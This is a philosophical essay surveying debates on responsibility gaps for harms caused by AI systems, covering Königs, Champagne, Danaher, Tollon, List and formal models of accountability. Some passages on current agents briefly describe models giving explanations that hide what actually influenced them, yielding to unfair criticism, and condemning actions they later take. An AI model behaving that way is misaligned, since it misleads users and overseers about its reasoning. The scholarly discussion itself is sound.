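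Köhler, Roughley and Sauer appeal to the everyday conception of accountability, but Köhler has confirmed to Königs that their account is about who can justly be blamed, and not just about whom people do blame. In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) objects to reading a gap as only a mismatch with people's actual practice of assigning responsibility, because people could then get rid of the gap by changing the practice. Surveys can still help to show what the everyday rules are, but they aren't decisive, because people sometimes break their own rules. For example, those who blamed the user less because the AI had two components would probably not defend a rule to that effect.

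### Volcanoes and ladders

Himmelreich and Köhler think that people's reactions deserve some weight. They ask why responsibility gaps would be a moral problem at all, since nobody is responsible for a volcano or a meteor strike either, and people don't find that morally troubling in the same way. Their main answer is that harm from AI strongly resembles harm that people do with things they have made, and people judge that someone is responsible in other cases of that kind. If such judgments are any guide to what is morally right, it is troubling when nobody is responsible for harm done by AI.

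To test how far the resemblance goes, suppose a new ladder snaps and its owner breaks his back. He will reasonably suspect the manufacturer, because ladders seldom snap unless somebody has made them badly or misused them. Now suppose an investigation finds a flaw in the metal that no known test could have detected. Many people would now call the injury an accident, even though the manufacturer made money from the ladder and the ladder is an artefact, like the car of the careful driver with the sun in her eyes.

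So the resemblance to artefacts is a good reason to presume that somebody was at fault, and to investigate. We have no such reason when a volcano causes the harm. The resemblance is a much weaker reason to keep demanding blame once the investigation has cleared everybody. It may also explain why people keep demanding it, since they are used to finding a culprit behind this sort of harm and still expect one after reading the report.

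Someone who believes in responsibility gaps could reply that those who profit from a risk shouldn't leave others to bear the losses. That seems right, but it is mainly an argument for compensation. Königs distinguishes being to blame from "moral liability for damages", a moral duty to compensate someone for damage one has caused. He allows that people might justly have to pay even if they are not to blame.

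Himmelreich and Köhler also give two reasons that concern consequences. As public agencies hand decisions over to AI, gaps could leave politicians and civil servants unaccountable for those decisions, which would be bad for democracy. Gaps could also lead to bans on AI or widespread mistrust of it, depriving people of benefits such as safer roads. These are sensible reasons to want fewer gaps, but they don't help establish clause (1) in any particular case, because blame can be useful without being fitting.

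On the accident view, a harm that nobody could reasonably have been expected to prevent is an accident, whether or not AI was involved. Oimann and Tollon count the 2017 chapter among the works that take this view, along with an article by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller on robots in war. In a passage that Champagne quotes in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (2025), the philosopher Huzeyfe Demirtas imagines a soldier who shoots an arrow into a war zone. If she took all reasonable precautions and the arrow kills somebody, she isn't responsible for the death. Demirtas thinks the same is true if she deploys an AI system with equal care.

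The accident view is convincing as far as it goes, but it is hard to apply. Königs points out that AI is so new and unpredictable that it is often unclear how much care its makers owe and which risks they should anticipate. He therefore expects people to receive more blame than they deserve in some cases and less in others. A company that calls a harm a pure accident is partly claiming that its precautions were adequate, and the injured person may have good reason to doubt that. But her doubt is about whether there is a fitting candidate to hold to account. It gives her no reason to think that someone must answer for the harm even if the company is right.

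### Does Königs deny that gaps exist?

Kneer and Christen list Königs among the sceptics about responsibility gaps. Champagne takes him to accept that gaps exist and to deny only that they are a problem. Königs's own position is more cautious than either reading suggests. He declines to rule gaps out, says that believers in them have not explained when they occur, and argues that gaps would not be much of a worry if they existed.

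For Königs, a responsibility gap exists when nobody is responsible for something an autonomous system does, and the system's autonomy is the reason. He considers adding a condition that people want to hold somebody to account, but treats it as optional, since one can ask whether an absence of responsibility matters even if nobody wants this. By "demand" he means only this desire, whereas the demand in clause (1) concerns what it seems fitting to do.

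Königs notices the difference and reads Köhler, Roughley and Sauer as requiring that it be "surely appropriate" to hold somebody responsible. He says that if this is part of the definition, his claim is that there are no responsibility gaps. Much of the confusion about his view arises because he accepts the possibility of gaps on his own definition but rejects them on the 2017 one. However, clause (1) contains the word "seems", so he could also admit that a case meets the 2017 conditions and add that the appearance is misleading.

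Königs's most useful conclusion is that responsibility gaps can plausibly arise only where the harm is not due to carelessness or malice. He imagines an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle that she can't control or predict with any precision, and who makes no effort to anticipate or reduce the risks. The vehicle injures some bystanders. Like Köhler, he thinks its unpredictability doesn't excuse her.

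He then challenges believers in gaps to describe conduct that would be blameworthy if it led an ordinary machine to cause harm, but is blameless because the machine was autonomous, which is difficult to do. The developers of the heating system don't fit the description, because people who took that much care over an ordinary pump would be blameless too. The explosion therefore doesn't create a gap on Königs's definition. But the 2017 conditions don't require the machine's autonomy to be what excuses people. Someone who uses them can accept his limit on gaps and still ask whether somebody should answer for the explosion.

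### What the victims might be owed

With this limit, Königs can also answer the worry that gaps would make people careless. If nobody could justly blame, punish or seek compensation from the makers of autonomous systems, the makers would have less reason to prevent harm. But if gaps never excuse carelessness, careless makers still face all three. Only those who took proper care escape, and there is no point in deterring them.

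Sparrow also has an argument that doesn't depend on incentives. He holds that respect for one's enemies requires that someone accept responsibility for the decision to kill them, or at least that someone can be held responsible for it. Otherwise an army treats them "like vermin". A believer in gaps needs this kind of argument, because it bases the demand on the event itself, the killing of a person who is owed respect.

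Königs replies that an attack can meet the usual rules of just conduct in war even if no one is responsible for it. The rules require armies to attack only military targets, to keep unintended harm in proportion to the military advantage, and to use the least harmful means available. He adds that an army could show respect in other ways, such as by building monuments to the dead, and that saving even one life matters more than sending a respectful message.

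The monuments are a weak answer to Sparrow, who is concerned with how an army treats people when it kills them. Königs is more persuasive when he says that the best way to respect civilians is to avoid killing them, which could favour an autonomous weapon if it made fewer mistakes. A commander could also do much of what Sparrow asks by facing the families, explaining why she sent the weapon, and defending or regretting the decision. That would make her answerable for the deaths. The demand for respect seems to support answerability much more clearly than it supports blame.

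### Champagne's reply

Champagne argues that nobody can consistently accept that responsibility gaps exist and be unconcerned about them. He compares the term "responsibility gap" to "calamity". A hurricane far out at sea may not be a problem for anyone, but a calamity must, by definition, bother someone. He reasons that being able to assign responsibility is good, so being unable to assign it is bad, and that anyone who understands the phrase should see this.

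This has little force against Königs, who had already said that if gaps were bad by definition, he would deny that there are any. Champagne acknowledges this and says he would count that change as incremental progress. But it would change only how Königs describes his view. To show that somebody should answer for the heating explosion, one has to say something about the explosion itself, which an analysis of the word "gap" can't do.

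Champagne's objection to the limit on gaps is more substantial. Königs excludes harms "due to" carelessness, but Champagne thinks that nothing a truly autonomous robot does is due to its makers in the relevant sense, because its choices are its own once it is out in the world. If it spontaneously murdered someone, he says, it would make no difference whether Disney or the Taliban had built it.

That might be true of a robot whose choices had no connection with how anyone made it, but it is hard to believe of AI systems that people train. Champagne grants that an AI soldier will tend to pick the correct targets. It does so because of its training, so it matters a good deal who trained it and how carefully. A careless trainer can make bad choices more likely even if the training doesn't determine each choice.

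Champagne also answers Demirtas's arrow example. In the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, the hero owns a revolver whose bullets are cartoon cowboys that decide for themselves where to fly. Champagne asks whether anyone would give the police such a gun, and whether an officer would be responsible if a bullet chose its own direction. This example captures something the arrow leaves out, because an AI system can do harm while working just as its makers built it to.

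But the obvious person to blame is whoever issued the gun. For there to be no fitting candidate, there must have been an excellent reason to issue it, perhaps that the cowboys hit far fewer bystanders than ordinary bullets do, and everyone must have taken great care. The case for blaming anybody then looks much weaker. It is also less clear that blame is missing, although some people will no doubt still feel that it is.

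### The retribution gap

That feeling could cause trouble even if it is mistaken, which is the main point of Danaher's argument about retribution. Danaher says that when people are harmed, they look for a wrongdoer who deserves punishment. As robots cause more of the harm, people will often find no such person. He calls this a retribution gap.

Such a gap could exist in the heating case even if Köhler is right that the explosion was an accident. Danaher's argument isn't evidence for clause (1), because wanting a culprit doesn't make it fitting to demand one.

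In a 2023 draft of their paper, Kneer and Christen describe the psychological evidence that people are natural retributivists as mixed, since some of it suggests that punishment serves social purposes. Their own results do fit Danaher's prediction that people will look for someone to hold responsible. They also distinguish two dangers that he groups together as "moral scapegoating". The first is that people may misplace blame by accident, condemning engineers who took every precaution or blaming the machine and excusing a careless human. The mock jurors who raised the victim's share of the blame when they could no longer blame the AI are an especially unpleasant example. The second is that a company may encourage people to blame the machine. Danaher also fears that people will lose trust in the law if courts repeatedly refuse to punish anyone for serious harm.

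Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, accepts that people have these retributive intuitions but argues that they can't justify punishment when a robot causes harm and there is no clear candidate for blame. His argument is meant to debunk the intuitions, that is, to undermine them by explaining where they come from. He compares them to implicit biases and thinks people should take responsibility for having them. If he is right, the sensible response to a retribution gap is to work on the desire for retribution rather than find someone to punish. But his conclusion is about punishment, and clause (1) can be true even when nothing harsher than resentment is fitting.

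Königs briefly considers whether responsibility gaps could be bad because they frustrate people's desire to blame. He finds it odd to wish for more blameworthiness in the world just so that people can satisfy that desire. He is surely right, but Danaher's practical worry remains, since a frustrated public may well turn on someone who did nothing wrong.

### Gaps that might be welcome

Danaher later defended some responsibility gaps in a 2022 paper, *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, which Königs cites for the suggestion that such gaps may have something positive about them. Danaher argues that some moral choices are tragic because no option satisfies all the competing considerations. Suppose two patients need a hospital's last ventilator and have equally good claims to it. The doctor who decides may feel guilty for years, even if she decided as well as anyone could.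 Delegating the choice to a colleague only moves the burden to the colleague. He thinks delegating it to a machine could reduce the burden, but only if people accept the resulting responsibility gap.

This is a reason to doubt that a lack of accountability is always bad, as Champagne's definition implies. But it applies only to a fairly narrow range of cases. When the heating system shook a gas fitting loose, there was no tragic choice for anyone to be spared. Even in the hospital, someone has to decide in advance how the machine will choose between patients, and that person faces much the same dilemma, though without knowing whose lives are at stake.

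The benefit also depends on how the patients' families react. If they accept that nobody is to blame, the doctor is better off and the families may be no worse off. If they look for a culprit anyway, as Danaher predicted in an earlier paper, they are likely to blame the doctor who let the machine decide.

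## Whether an AI system can be a fitting candidate

Families who want someone to blame could also blame the machine, as many participants in the experiments did. If blaming the machine were fitting, clause (2.1) would be false even if every human had behaved perfectly. The argument for a gap rules this out with premises 5 and 6, which are that only a moral agent is a fitting candidate and that AI systems are not moral agents.

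### Does the definition allow for machines?

Clause (1) mentions only persons, which could be read as meaning that a machine can never be a candidate. That reading has strange results. There would be a responsibility gap even if an AI system fully understood why it was wrong to kill a patient, killed her out of spite, and deserved all the blame.

It makes more sense to count as a candidate anything that people might fittingly blame. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* paraphrases the 2017 conditions this way, describing a gap as a situation in which "no candidate could appropriately be held accountable". Philosophers also often use "person" for any being with the right mental capacities, human or not, which supports the same reading.

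People may have had a human in mind when it seemed fitting to them to hold someone to account. But if everyone in an office suspects the caretaker of a theft and the accountant did it, they have suspected the wrong person, and there is still someone to blame.

### Tollon's case for exemption

Tollon (2022), in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, argues that AI systems are exempt from blame, as small children are, rather than merely excused for particular acts. An agent can be exempt in one respect but not another. Following Shoemaker, Tollon says it may not be fitting to resent psychopaths, because they cannot appreciate why what they did was wrong, but people can still think badly of their character and expect them to give reasons. He therefore considers attributability, answerability and accountability separately, and concludes that AI is exempt from all three.

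Attributability concerns an agent's character and values. Tollon says that existing AI systems don't care about anything, and that any values they stand for come from the people who designed and deployed them. The point about the values' origin is weak, since children get many of their values from their parents and those values still become their own. The point about caring is more serious, because although a model may be blunt or overcautious across thousands of conversations, a stable habit isn't obviously the same as caring about something.

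Tollon, following Shoemaker, takes answerability to concern the quality of an agent's judgement. He distinguishes an explanation, which describes how a system arrived at an output, from a justification, which appeals to standards outside the system. In 2022 he held that AI could provide only technical explanations and so had no judgement to assess. AI agents are no longer limited to such explanations. An agent asked why it merged two patients' files may give an answer that at least has the form of a justification, saying that the matching names and birth dates looked like enough evidence but that it ought to have checked the addresses.

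Tollon also discusses Daniel Tigard's more modest idea of "technological answerability", which requires only that a system give users answers they can understand, such as why Netflix suggested a particular show. He warns that companies could use psychologically satisfying answers to gloss over ethical problems in their designs. This concern is more urgent now that AI systems' answers are so fluent.

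Accountability is what matters for the 2017 conditions. Tollon treats the anger in blame as a complaint that somebody failed to consider your interests, and he argues that current AI systems can't weigh people's interests in the relevant way. They also can't take the perspective of someone they have harmed, so they couldn't appreciate the complaint.

Whether this is still right depends on what weighing interests involves. An AI agent can route deliveries away from a street because the lorries would wake people up, and it can describe quite accurately how a patient feels when her dentist gives her the wrong drug. If weighing interests means letting them affect one's choices, AI agents can do it, though unevenly. If the interests have to matter to the agent, the answer again depends on whether it cares about anything, and perhaps on whether it is conscious. Tollon says that no AI is conscious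 yet but leaves open whether one could be.

### Values that somebody else installed

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä argue that a robot might not be responsible for what it does even if it were conscious, had emotions and reflected critically on its own values. Engineers therefore can't answer their argument by promising to add these capacities to the next model, as they can whenever a philosopher names a capacity that machines lack.

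They rely on an example from Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but has decided, after years of reflection, that other things matter more. Their dean wants Beth to work more, so he hires brainwashers, who secretly replace her values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it as much, and would endorse her way of life on reflection. Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, even though their minds are now alike in every relevant respect. If so, autonomy depends on how an agent acquired its values.

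Mele holds that a value is not authentically an agent's own if she can't get rid of it and did not arrange this herself. Hakli and Mäkelä apply this condition to robots. A robot can learn a great deal for itself, but it needs a goal, such as maximising a reward function, before it has any reason to learn. Engineers supplied that goal, and the robot can't get rid of it. Everything the robot learns afterwards develops from a value that is not its own, which undermines its responsibility for the resulting actions.

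The obvious objection is that genes and upbringing shape humans too. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that the kind of shaping matters, and that engineering is closer to what happened to Beth than to an ordinary childhood. But they also say that a compelled value need not come from an agent, which makes it difficult to exempt humans from the same argument. A baby doesn't choose to dislike pain or to want company, can't stop doing either, and learns almost everything else under their influence. Hakli and Mäkelä contrast robots with a mercenary who comes to regret the killing, gives up nearly all his values and becomes a peace activist. He presumably changed because other people's suffering began to trouble him, but he never chose to have the capacity to be troubled by it.

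The argument also fits today's language models less well than it fits the robots Hakli and Mäkelä had in mind. Developers use rewards to adjust a model during training, but the finished model doesn't usually consult a reward function when it acts, and a new instruction can change its immediate goal in seconds. However, a company can also retrain the model to have different priorities, which counts against its autonomy because it closely resembles what the dean did to Beth.

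In *Designing responsible agents*, Gudmunsen compares artificial agents with the "design cases" in the literature on free will, which are thought experiments about agents who seem to lack responsibility because somebody designed them. Gudmunsen argues that designed agents can be responsible under all the mainstream theories of responsibility, though some theories make one much harder to build than others. That seems the better conclusion, because an AI system's origins may be a reason to look closely at whether it can revise its values, but they don't settle on their own whether it can be responsible.

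### Companies as a precedent

People already blame some agents that aren't human beings. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that certain companies, courts and states have goals and act on them, and that some of these organisations are responsible for what they do in their own right. He proposes that any agent is fit to bear responsibility if it meets these conditions:

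- moral agency: it can judge its choices to be right or wrong, and respond appropriately to those judgements;
- knowledge: it has the information it needs to make those judgements, or reasonable access to it;
- control: it has the control required to choose between its options.

A company can have a compliance department and an ethics committee to make its judgments. People can object to what it did, and it can reply with reasons or change its policy. List follows Philip Pettit in calling such an agent "conversable". List sees no reason why this ability would require a biological body or a committee. He suggests that group agents are already a kind of artificial intelligence, with social instead of electronic hardware.

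List argues that an AI system can be responsible only if it has the right capacities. It doesn't become responsible just because no human is, and he points out that nobody would reason that way about a hurricane. He considers it an empirical question whether any existing system has those capacities, and he doesn't claim that any does.

The corporate precedent is weaker than it first appears. A company can discuss its conduct because it employs people who can discuss theirs. List replies that what matters is whether the organisation as a whole responds to reasons, however it manages to do so. That is a fair reply, but companies show only that a non-human agent with human members can meet his conditions, and we would need a further argument to extend this to something without human members.

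The University of Oxford's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* illustrates the difficulty using organisations that have handed part of their work to AI. It argues that a group is culpable for a particular action only if it could apply its understanding of morality to that action, and that a mixed group can do this only if humans play an appropriate role in bringing the action about. On this view, Boeing could still employ many thoughtful people and not be culpable for something its AI systems did without them. Premise 7, which excludes the company as a candidate, would then become more plausible as companies automate, though people could still blame a company for choosing to operate that way.

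Hakli and Mäkelä reject the precedent altogether. They think a group's members remain in control of its purposes and actions, so it is unfair to hold the group itself morally responsible. They admit that this objection doesn't fully apply to robots, which can act without continuous human control. List makes the same observation and takes it as support for his own view.

### What current agents can do

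In the dental practice case, the agent could have compared the two women's addresses, and it could have left the files alone. So it may well meet List's conditions of knowledge and control, at least in a case like this, though moral agency is a harder condition to meet.

That condition includes the ability to make moral judgements. If the practice manager tells the agent about the patient's allergic reaction, it can explain that merging files on thin evidence put her at risk, that her safety mattered more than a tidy database, and that it should have asked first. It can do this for situations its makers never considered. In *The point of blaming AI systems*, accepted in 2023, Altehenger and Menges denied that systems like ChatGPT could explain or justify their decisions. Models now routinely produce justifications, so the open question is whether these indicate why the models acted.

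An agent must also respond appropriately to its judgements, and fluent moral talk is much weaker evidence that it does. An agent may condemn an action when asked about it, then take the same action during a long task. People also fall short of their own standards, and others blame them on the assumption that they could have acted on their better judgement. But it is often unclear whether the judgement an AI agent expresses is closely connected to the process that selects its actions.

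An AI system's response to criticism is also hard to interpret. When a user says that a model has made a mistake, it will often apologise and change its answer, sometimes even when the answer was right. An agent that gives way to every complaint may be reacting only to displeasure. One could test this by criticising the model once fairly and once unfairly. If it grasps the reasons behind criticism, it should admit the real mistake and politely reject the unfair complaint. Models can often do this, but how reliably depends on the model and on how hard the user pushes.

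The lesson also may not last. An agent that keeps no notes may apologise for a mistake one day and repeat it the next. Altehenger and Menges suggest that developers could train a system on a large "blame database" and let it learn from further criticism. They add that weakness of will couldn't then interfere, since a machine that had learned the lesson would act on it. This seems optimistic, because training that stops a model from carelessly merging patients' records may not stop it from carelessly merging suppliers' accounts.

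A model's reports about itself are even weaker evidence. Developers train models on vast amounts of human writing, which is full of remorse and excuses, and then train them in how to talk about themselves. One model's output may be that it feels terrible about the patient, and another's that it is only a program and feels nothing. Either output could repeat what training encouraged, so neither is much evidence of whether the model feels anything. If Sparrow is right that a machine must be able to suffer to be responsible, a model's apologies can't show that it is responsible.

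A model's account of why it did something is easier to check. If the agent's explanation for merging the files is that the birth dates matched, one can change the dates in a copy of the records so that they no longer match and see whether it still merges them. Such tests matter because a model's explanation can omit what influenced the model. For example, a model may adopt an answer that the user hinted at and then defend it without mentioning the hint. Humans also invent reasons, often sincerely, so an occasional false explanation wouldn't disqualify an agent. But if an agent's explanations had no regular connection with its conduct, its ability to hold a conversation wouldn't make it conversable in the relevant sense.

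None of this shows that current agents lack moral agency on List's account. They have more of what he requires than the systems of 2021 did, but it is uncertain whether their moral judgements guide their actions, as he also requires. Even if their judgements guided their actions better, that might not be enough for Tollon, who also requires a perspective from which the agent could appreciate the harm it had done.

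### Blame that works and blame that fits

Altehenger and Menges defend blaming AI systems without first showing that the systems are moral agents. They require only that a system have something like beliefs and goals, and the ability to act on them. They then ask whether blaming such a system would serve the same purposes as blaming people.

Altehenger and Menges's main example is a self-driving car that prioritizes getting its customers home quickly over the safety of pedestrians. By blaming the car, pedestrians can protest that their safety matters, show solidarity with the people it endangers, and start a discussion about how cars ought to behave. The car needn't understand any of this, since people also condemn dead slaveholders, who can't reply or improve. Altehenger and Menges doubt that blame could serve as retribution against a machine, because it probably wouldn't harm the machine,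 but they don't think retribution is valuable. They conclude that people have some reason to blame AI systems, though other reasons may outweigh it.

This can be right without making clause (2.1) false, because it concerns the use of blame, not whether blame fits. The slaveholders can't hear the blame now, but it fits them because they were moral agents when they acted. The example shows that blame doesn't have to reach its target, but not that the target can lack moral capacities. Altehenger and Menges themselves separate the two questions and accept that blaming a system is fully appropriate only if the system is blameworthy.

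Altehenger and Menges suggest that blaming a machine that isn't blameworthy may be unobjectionable. Blaming the innocent is usually wrong because it hurts them, and blaming a machine hurts nobody. But that doesn't make the blame fitting, just as a joke doesn't become funny because laughing at it is harmless. They also acknowledge that blaming the machine could distract people from a guilty designer or company, and say that in some such cases people should blame only the humans.

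One of Altehenger and Menges's arguments could support a stronger conclusion. T. M. Scanlon holds that to blame someone is roughly to judge that they have damaged a relationship and to change one's attitudes towards them accordingly. Altehenger and Menges imagine an AI system that replaces the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day* and starts to neglect the staff plan. Its users stop relying on it and order another. If blame is no more than this, an AI system could easily be a fitting target. But people also replace a toaster that burns the bread. Counting this as blame would make (2.1) false in a great many cases without giving the injured patient anything she lacked.

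A system can also respond to blame without being accountable. Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, distinguishes theories on which blame works by regulating behaviour from theories on which it makes people more sensitive to moral reasons. Blame regulates the behaviour of a telephone system that detects shouting, plays an apology and transfers the caller to a human, but nobody thinks the system is accountable for the long wait. An AI agent's reaction is far more sophisticated, but that alone doesn't make it accountable. Evidence that it changes course because it grasps what was wrong would count in its favour. Gogoshin assumes that AI systems can't deserve blame in the traditional sense, and thinks that people should worry more about the humans and agendas behind them.

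### Accountable to a small degree

Moral agency might come in degrees, as it seems to in growing children. A nine-year-old who breaks a window and lets her brother be punished for it is to blame, though less than an adult would be. An AI agent that grasps many moral reasons and acts on them some of the time might similarly be accountable to a small degree.

Suppose, on an invented scale, that the harm to the dental patient seems to call for accountability of degree 10. Every human involved has a complete excuse, so f(x) = 0 for each of them, but f(x) = 1 for the agent. Clause (2.1) is then false, because the agent is a fitting candidate. But (2.2) is true, because 1 is far less than 10, so the responsibility gap remains. Closing it by blaming the agent would require showing that the agent is accountable to the full degree, which is much more than showing that it is a moral agent of some sort.

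Some philosophers would give machines a share of responsibility even if they aren't full moral agents, because humans and machines can act together as a "hybrid" agent. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) object that if robots can't be moral agents, they can't be partially responsible either. This is convincing against the idea that contributing to an outcome is enough for partial responsibility, since a faulty ladder can contribute to a fall without being morally responsible for it. But it doesn't rule out that moral agency comes in degrees, a possibility they wondered about in their earlier paper.

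An agent that is exempt in some respects but not others may still not be accountable at all. If people could fittingly think badly of an agent's character, but the agent couldn't appreciate anyone's complaint, it would resemble the psychopath in Tollon's discussion. It would have zero accountability, and (2.1) would still be true if every human had an excuse.

A little accountability for the agent also wouldn't reduce anyone else's. Two people who plan a burglary together can both be fully to blame for it, because blame isn't a fixed quantity to be divided among candidates. If the practice manager carelessly let the agent merge files without a backup, she was just as careless even if the agent is also slightly to blame.

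## When candidates exist but the degree does not match

Even when there are fitting candidates, a gap can remain under clause (2.2) if they are accountable to a much smaller degree than the harm seems to call for. Giessler (2026) raises this worry about AI agents in slides summarising the philosopher Luciano Floridi. Everyone is responsible, "just not enough", because the user intended the goal but not the harm, the operator set up the deployment but not the specific act, and the developer built the system but not this behaviour.

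This mismatch is probably a more realistic worry than having no candidates at all, because after a serious accident investigators can usually find somebody who could have been a little more careful.

### Many hands

In the problem of many hands, many people each contribute a little to a harm, and none of them seems to deserve much of the blame. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem in 1980, when writing about public officials. Suppose a benefits office stops paying a disabled man by mistake, and he spends the winter without heating. One clerk misread a form, another assumed somebody had checked it, and a supervisor was behind with her post. Each of them made only a small slip.

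Part of the difficulty in real cases is finding out who did what, which Köhler, Roughley and Sauer would call blurring. It is harder to know what to say if the office has perfect records and the slips really were small.

Llorca Albareda (2025) argues in *Uncovering the gap* that the responsibility gap attributed to new AI systems reduces either to the problem of many hands or to a problem about whether groups can be responsible. If so, AI hasn't created a new kind of gap. But if the benefits office already has a gap, this argument doesn't remove it.

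As with nudging, Köhler, Roughley and Sauer conclude that the causal argument for a gap fails and that the everyday rules still apply. This is plausible, because people have long had views about how responsible someone is when they are one contributor among many. Suppose twenty households each pour a cup of old solvent down the drain and poison the village well. If each household knew about the others, "it was only a cup" is a poor excuse, and each is seriously to blame. They are much less to blame if each reasonably believed that it was the only one and that a single cup was harmless. The same rules apply to whoever organised the contributors, so a manager who divides up a job so that nobody sees the whole of it can be to blame for that arrangement, even if every worker has an excuse.

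But the failure of the causal argument shows only that the everyday rules can assign a degree of responsibility to each contributor. They might assign every household a low degree, while the poisoning of the village seems to warrant much more. Someone who believes in gaps can therefore accept what Köhler, Roughley and Sauer say about causation and still claim that (2.2) is true. To assess that claim, we need to know when several people's degrees would match D.

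### A worked example

Suppose that three people were a little careless in the earlier case of the dental patient whose file an AI agent merged with another woman's. The developer skipped a test, the deployer, who built the model into the records software, left backups switched off, and the user, a practice manager, typed a vague instruction. To use invented numbers, let D be 10, and let the developer, the deployer and the user be accountable to degrees 4, 3 and 1, and the AI agent not at all. Does this case contain a responsibility gap?

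Clause (2.2) requires that the degree to which it is fitting to hold "each of them" to account does not match D. This is better read as requiring that *nobody's* degree matches D. A single person whose degree differs from D can't be enough for a gap, because then almost every crime with a minor accomplice would have one. If a bank robber is accountable to degree 10 and the friend who lent him a car to degree 2, no accountability is missing. In the dental case, the highest degree is 4, so there is a gap.

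Someone might instead add the degrees together. The sum is 8, so there is still a gap, though a smaller one. But the two methods disagree about other cases:

| Degrees of accountability | Does anyone reach 10? | Does the sum reach 10? |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 3 and 1 | No, the highest is 4 | No, it is 8 |
| 4, 3 and 1, plus a careless regulator at 2 | No, the highest is 4 | Yes, exactly |
| 10, 3 and 1 | Yes | Yes, it is 14 |
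| 1,000 people at 0.01 each | No, the highest is 0.01 | Yes, exactly |

The last row is a serious problem for adding. A thousand people who are each to blame for almost nothing is about as pure a case of many hands as one could imagine, yet adding makes the gap disappear, even though the patient still couldn't find anyone whom it would be fair to reproach seriously. The regulator's row is also odd, because it implies that finding another slightly careless person can close a gap.

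A third approach, which Pettit proposes for cases like the ferry, treats the contributors as a group that is an agent in its own right. The group's degree of accountability needn't depend in any simple way on the degrees of its members. A company might be seriously at fault for having no safety procedure, even if writing one was nobody's job. If the company is accountable to degree 10, it is a candidate that matches D, and (2.2) is false.

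However, the developer, the deployer and the practice manager have different employers and never decided anything together, so it is hard to see them as a single agent. Da Silva (2024), in *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps*, raises a similar difficulty with blaming the company that made Matthias's lung cancer program, as many people would. Da Silva points out that various people could have built parts of such a program in a garage without forming a group agent that could take the blame.

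The appropriate comparison depends on what seemed fitting in clause (1), which refers to holding "some person or persons" to account. If it seems to the patient that somebody should be seriously to blame, only a candidate with a high degree of responsibility will match. If she instead thinks that the deployer deserves serious blame and the user a mild rebuke, we should compare each person's degree of responsibility with what seems fitting for that person. Neither comparison requires adding up the degrees of responsibility of different people.

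### Why blame may not add up

Adding degrees of accountability also faces a more basic objection. Suppose two heirs, neither knowing about the other, each put a lethal dose of poison in their uncle's tea. Each is as much to blame for his death as if they had acted alone. If a lone poisoner would be accountable to degree 10, each heir is too, and the sum is 20. Yet 10 units of that blame are not surplus, and neither heir is only half as accountable as a lone poisoner.

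Now suppose the heirs plan the murder together and each put in half a lethal dose. Some philosophers would say that each is less responsible for the death than a lone poisoner, because each supplied only part of the cause. Zimmerman disagrees, and warns against picturing responsibility as a pie in which each additional person leaves smaller slices for the others. He seems right about the heirs, at least when it comes to blame, since each intended the death and did everything the plan required of them.

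Compensation does divide like a pie. If the dental patient lost £9,000 in wages, the payments to her should total £9,000, so the more the deployer pays, the less the developer has to pay. This may be why people talk about shares of blame. The mock jurors who had to divide fault into percentages were also treating it as a fixed total.

Even formal measures of responsibility don't always add up to a fixed total. *Responsibility and blame* (2003) measures how close a person's action came to making the difference. The degree is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that action. Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle and it shatters. If both rocks were needed, k is 0 for each child, so each is responsible to degree 1 and the total is 2. If either rock would have been enough, one throw would have to change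 before the other mattered, so k is 1, each child is responsible to degree 1/2, and the total is 1.

This measure also gives 1/2 to each of the heirs with lethal doses, which would be a strange measure of two murderers' blame. But the paper suggests that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for it. It also gives an example in which two people dump waste and both receive 1/2, although intuitively the one who dumped 900 pounds bears more responsibility. So this isn't a measure of how much blame is fitting, and one can't simply insert its results into (2.2).

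### Elected dictatorships and feedback loops

Naumov and Tao do not use degrees of responsibility. They define a person as responsible for an outcome if, at some point in the decision process, that person had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever everyone else did. This is a version of the idea that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise.

One of their examples is the procedure for launching an American nuclear missile. The President has to order the launch, and two officers then have to turn keys that are too far apart for one person to reach both. If the missile flies, all three are responsible, because each could have stopped it. If the country is under attack and the President orders nothing, nobody is responsible for the failure to retaliate. The President couldn't have guaranteed a launch, since either officer might have refused to turn a key. (Naumov and Tao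 note that the President is still responsible in another sense, for seeing to it that no strike happened.)

They prove only one kind of procedure to be free of gaps when information is perfect, the "elected dictatorship". In such a procedure, every possible course of the decision includes a point at which one person could have guaranteed either result. Their example is a dean who can settle a question herself or pass it to a committee of three, which decides by majority. No member of the committee can guarantee a result, so none of them is ever responsible. The dean is always responsible, because she could have decided the question herself.

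The theorem bears mainly on (2.1), because under Naumov and Tao's definition a person is either responsible or not. Suppose the dean has excellent reasons to trust the committee and it makes a disastrous decision. The procedure counts as free of gaps, but the dean may be accountable only to degree 1 when the disaster seems to warrant degree 10. Removing the kind of gap that Naumov and Tao define could therefore leave (2.2) true.

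Even for (2.1), Naumov and Tao's definition departs from everyday judgments. If the heirs poison the tea at the same moment, neither could have prevented the death alone, so by that definition neither is responsible for it and there is a responsibility gap. Under the everyday rules, both are to blame. Their results are still useful to someone designing a procedure who wants one person to be able to stop any given outcome.

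Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, prove a result that is much closer to (2.2). They model groups of humans and AI agents that influence one another, and require any legitimate way of assigning responsibility to meet four conditions:

- someone is responsible for an outcome only if they causally contributed to it;
- nobody's responsibility exceeds what they could predict;
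- for every type of outcome, at least one party bears more than trivial responsibility;
- the parties' shares account for all the responsibility there is.

Tibebu and Shemtaga prove that, within their model, no assignment can meet all four conditions if the AI agents are autonomous enough and the group contains a feedback loop of humans and machines. The threshold for autonomy is 1 − 1/n, where n is the size of the smallest such loop. More oversight doesn't help as long as the agents stay equally autonomous.

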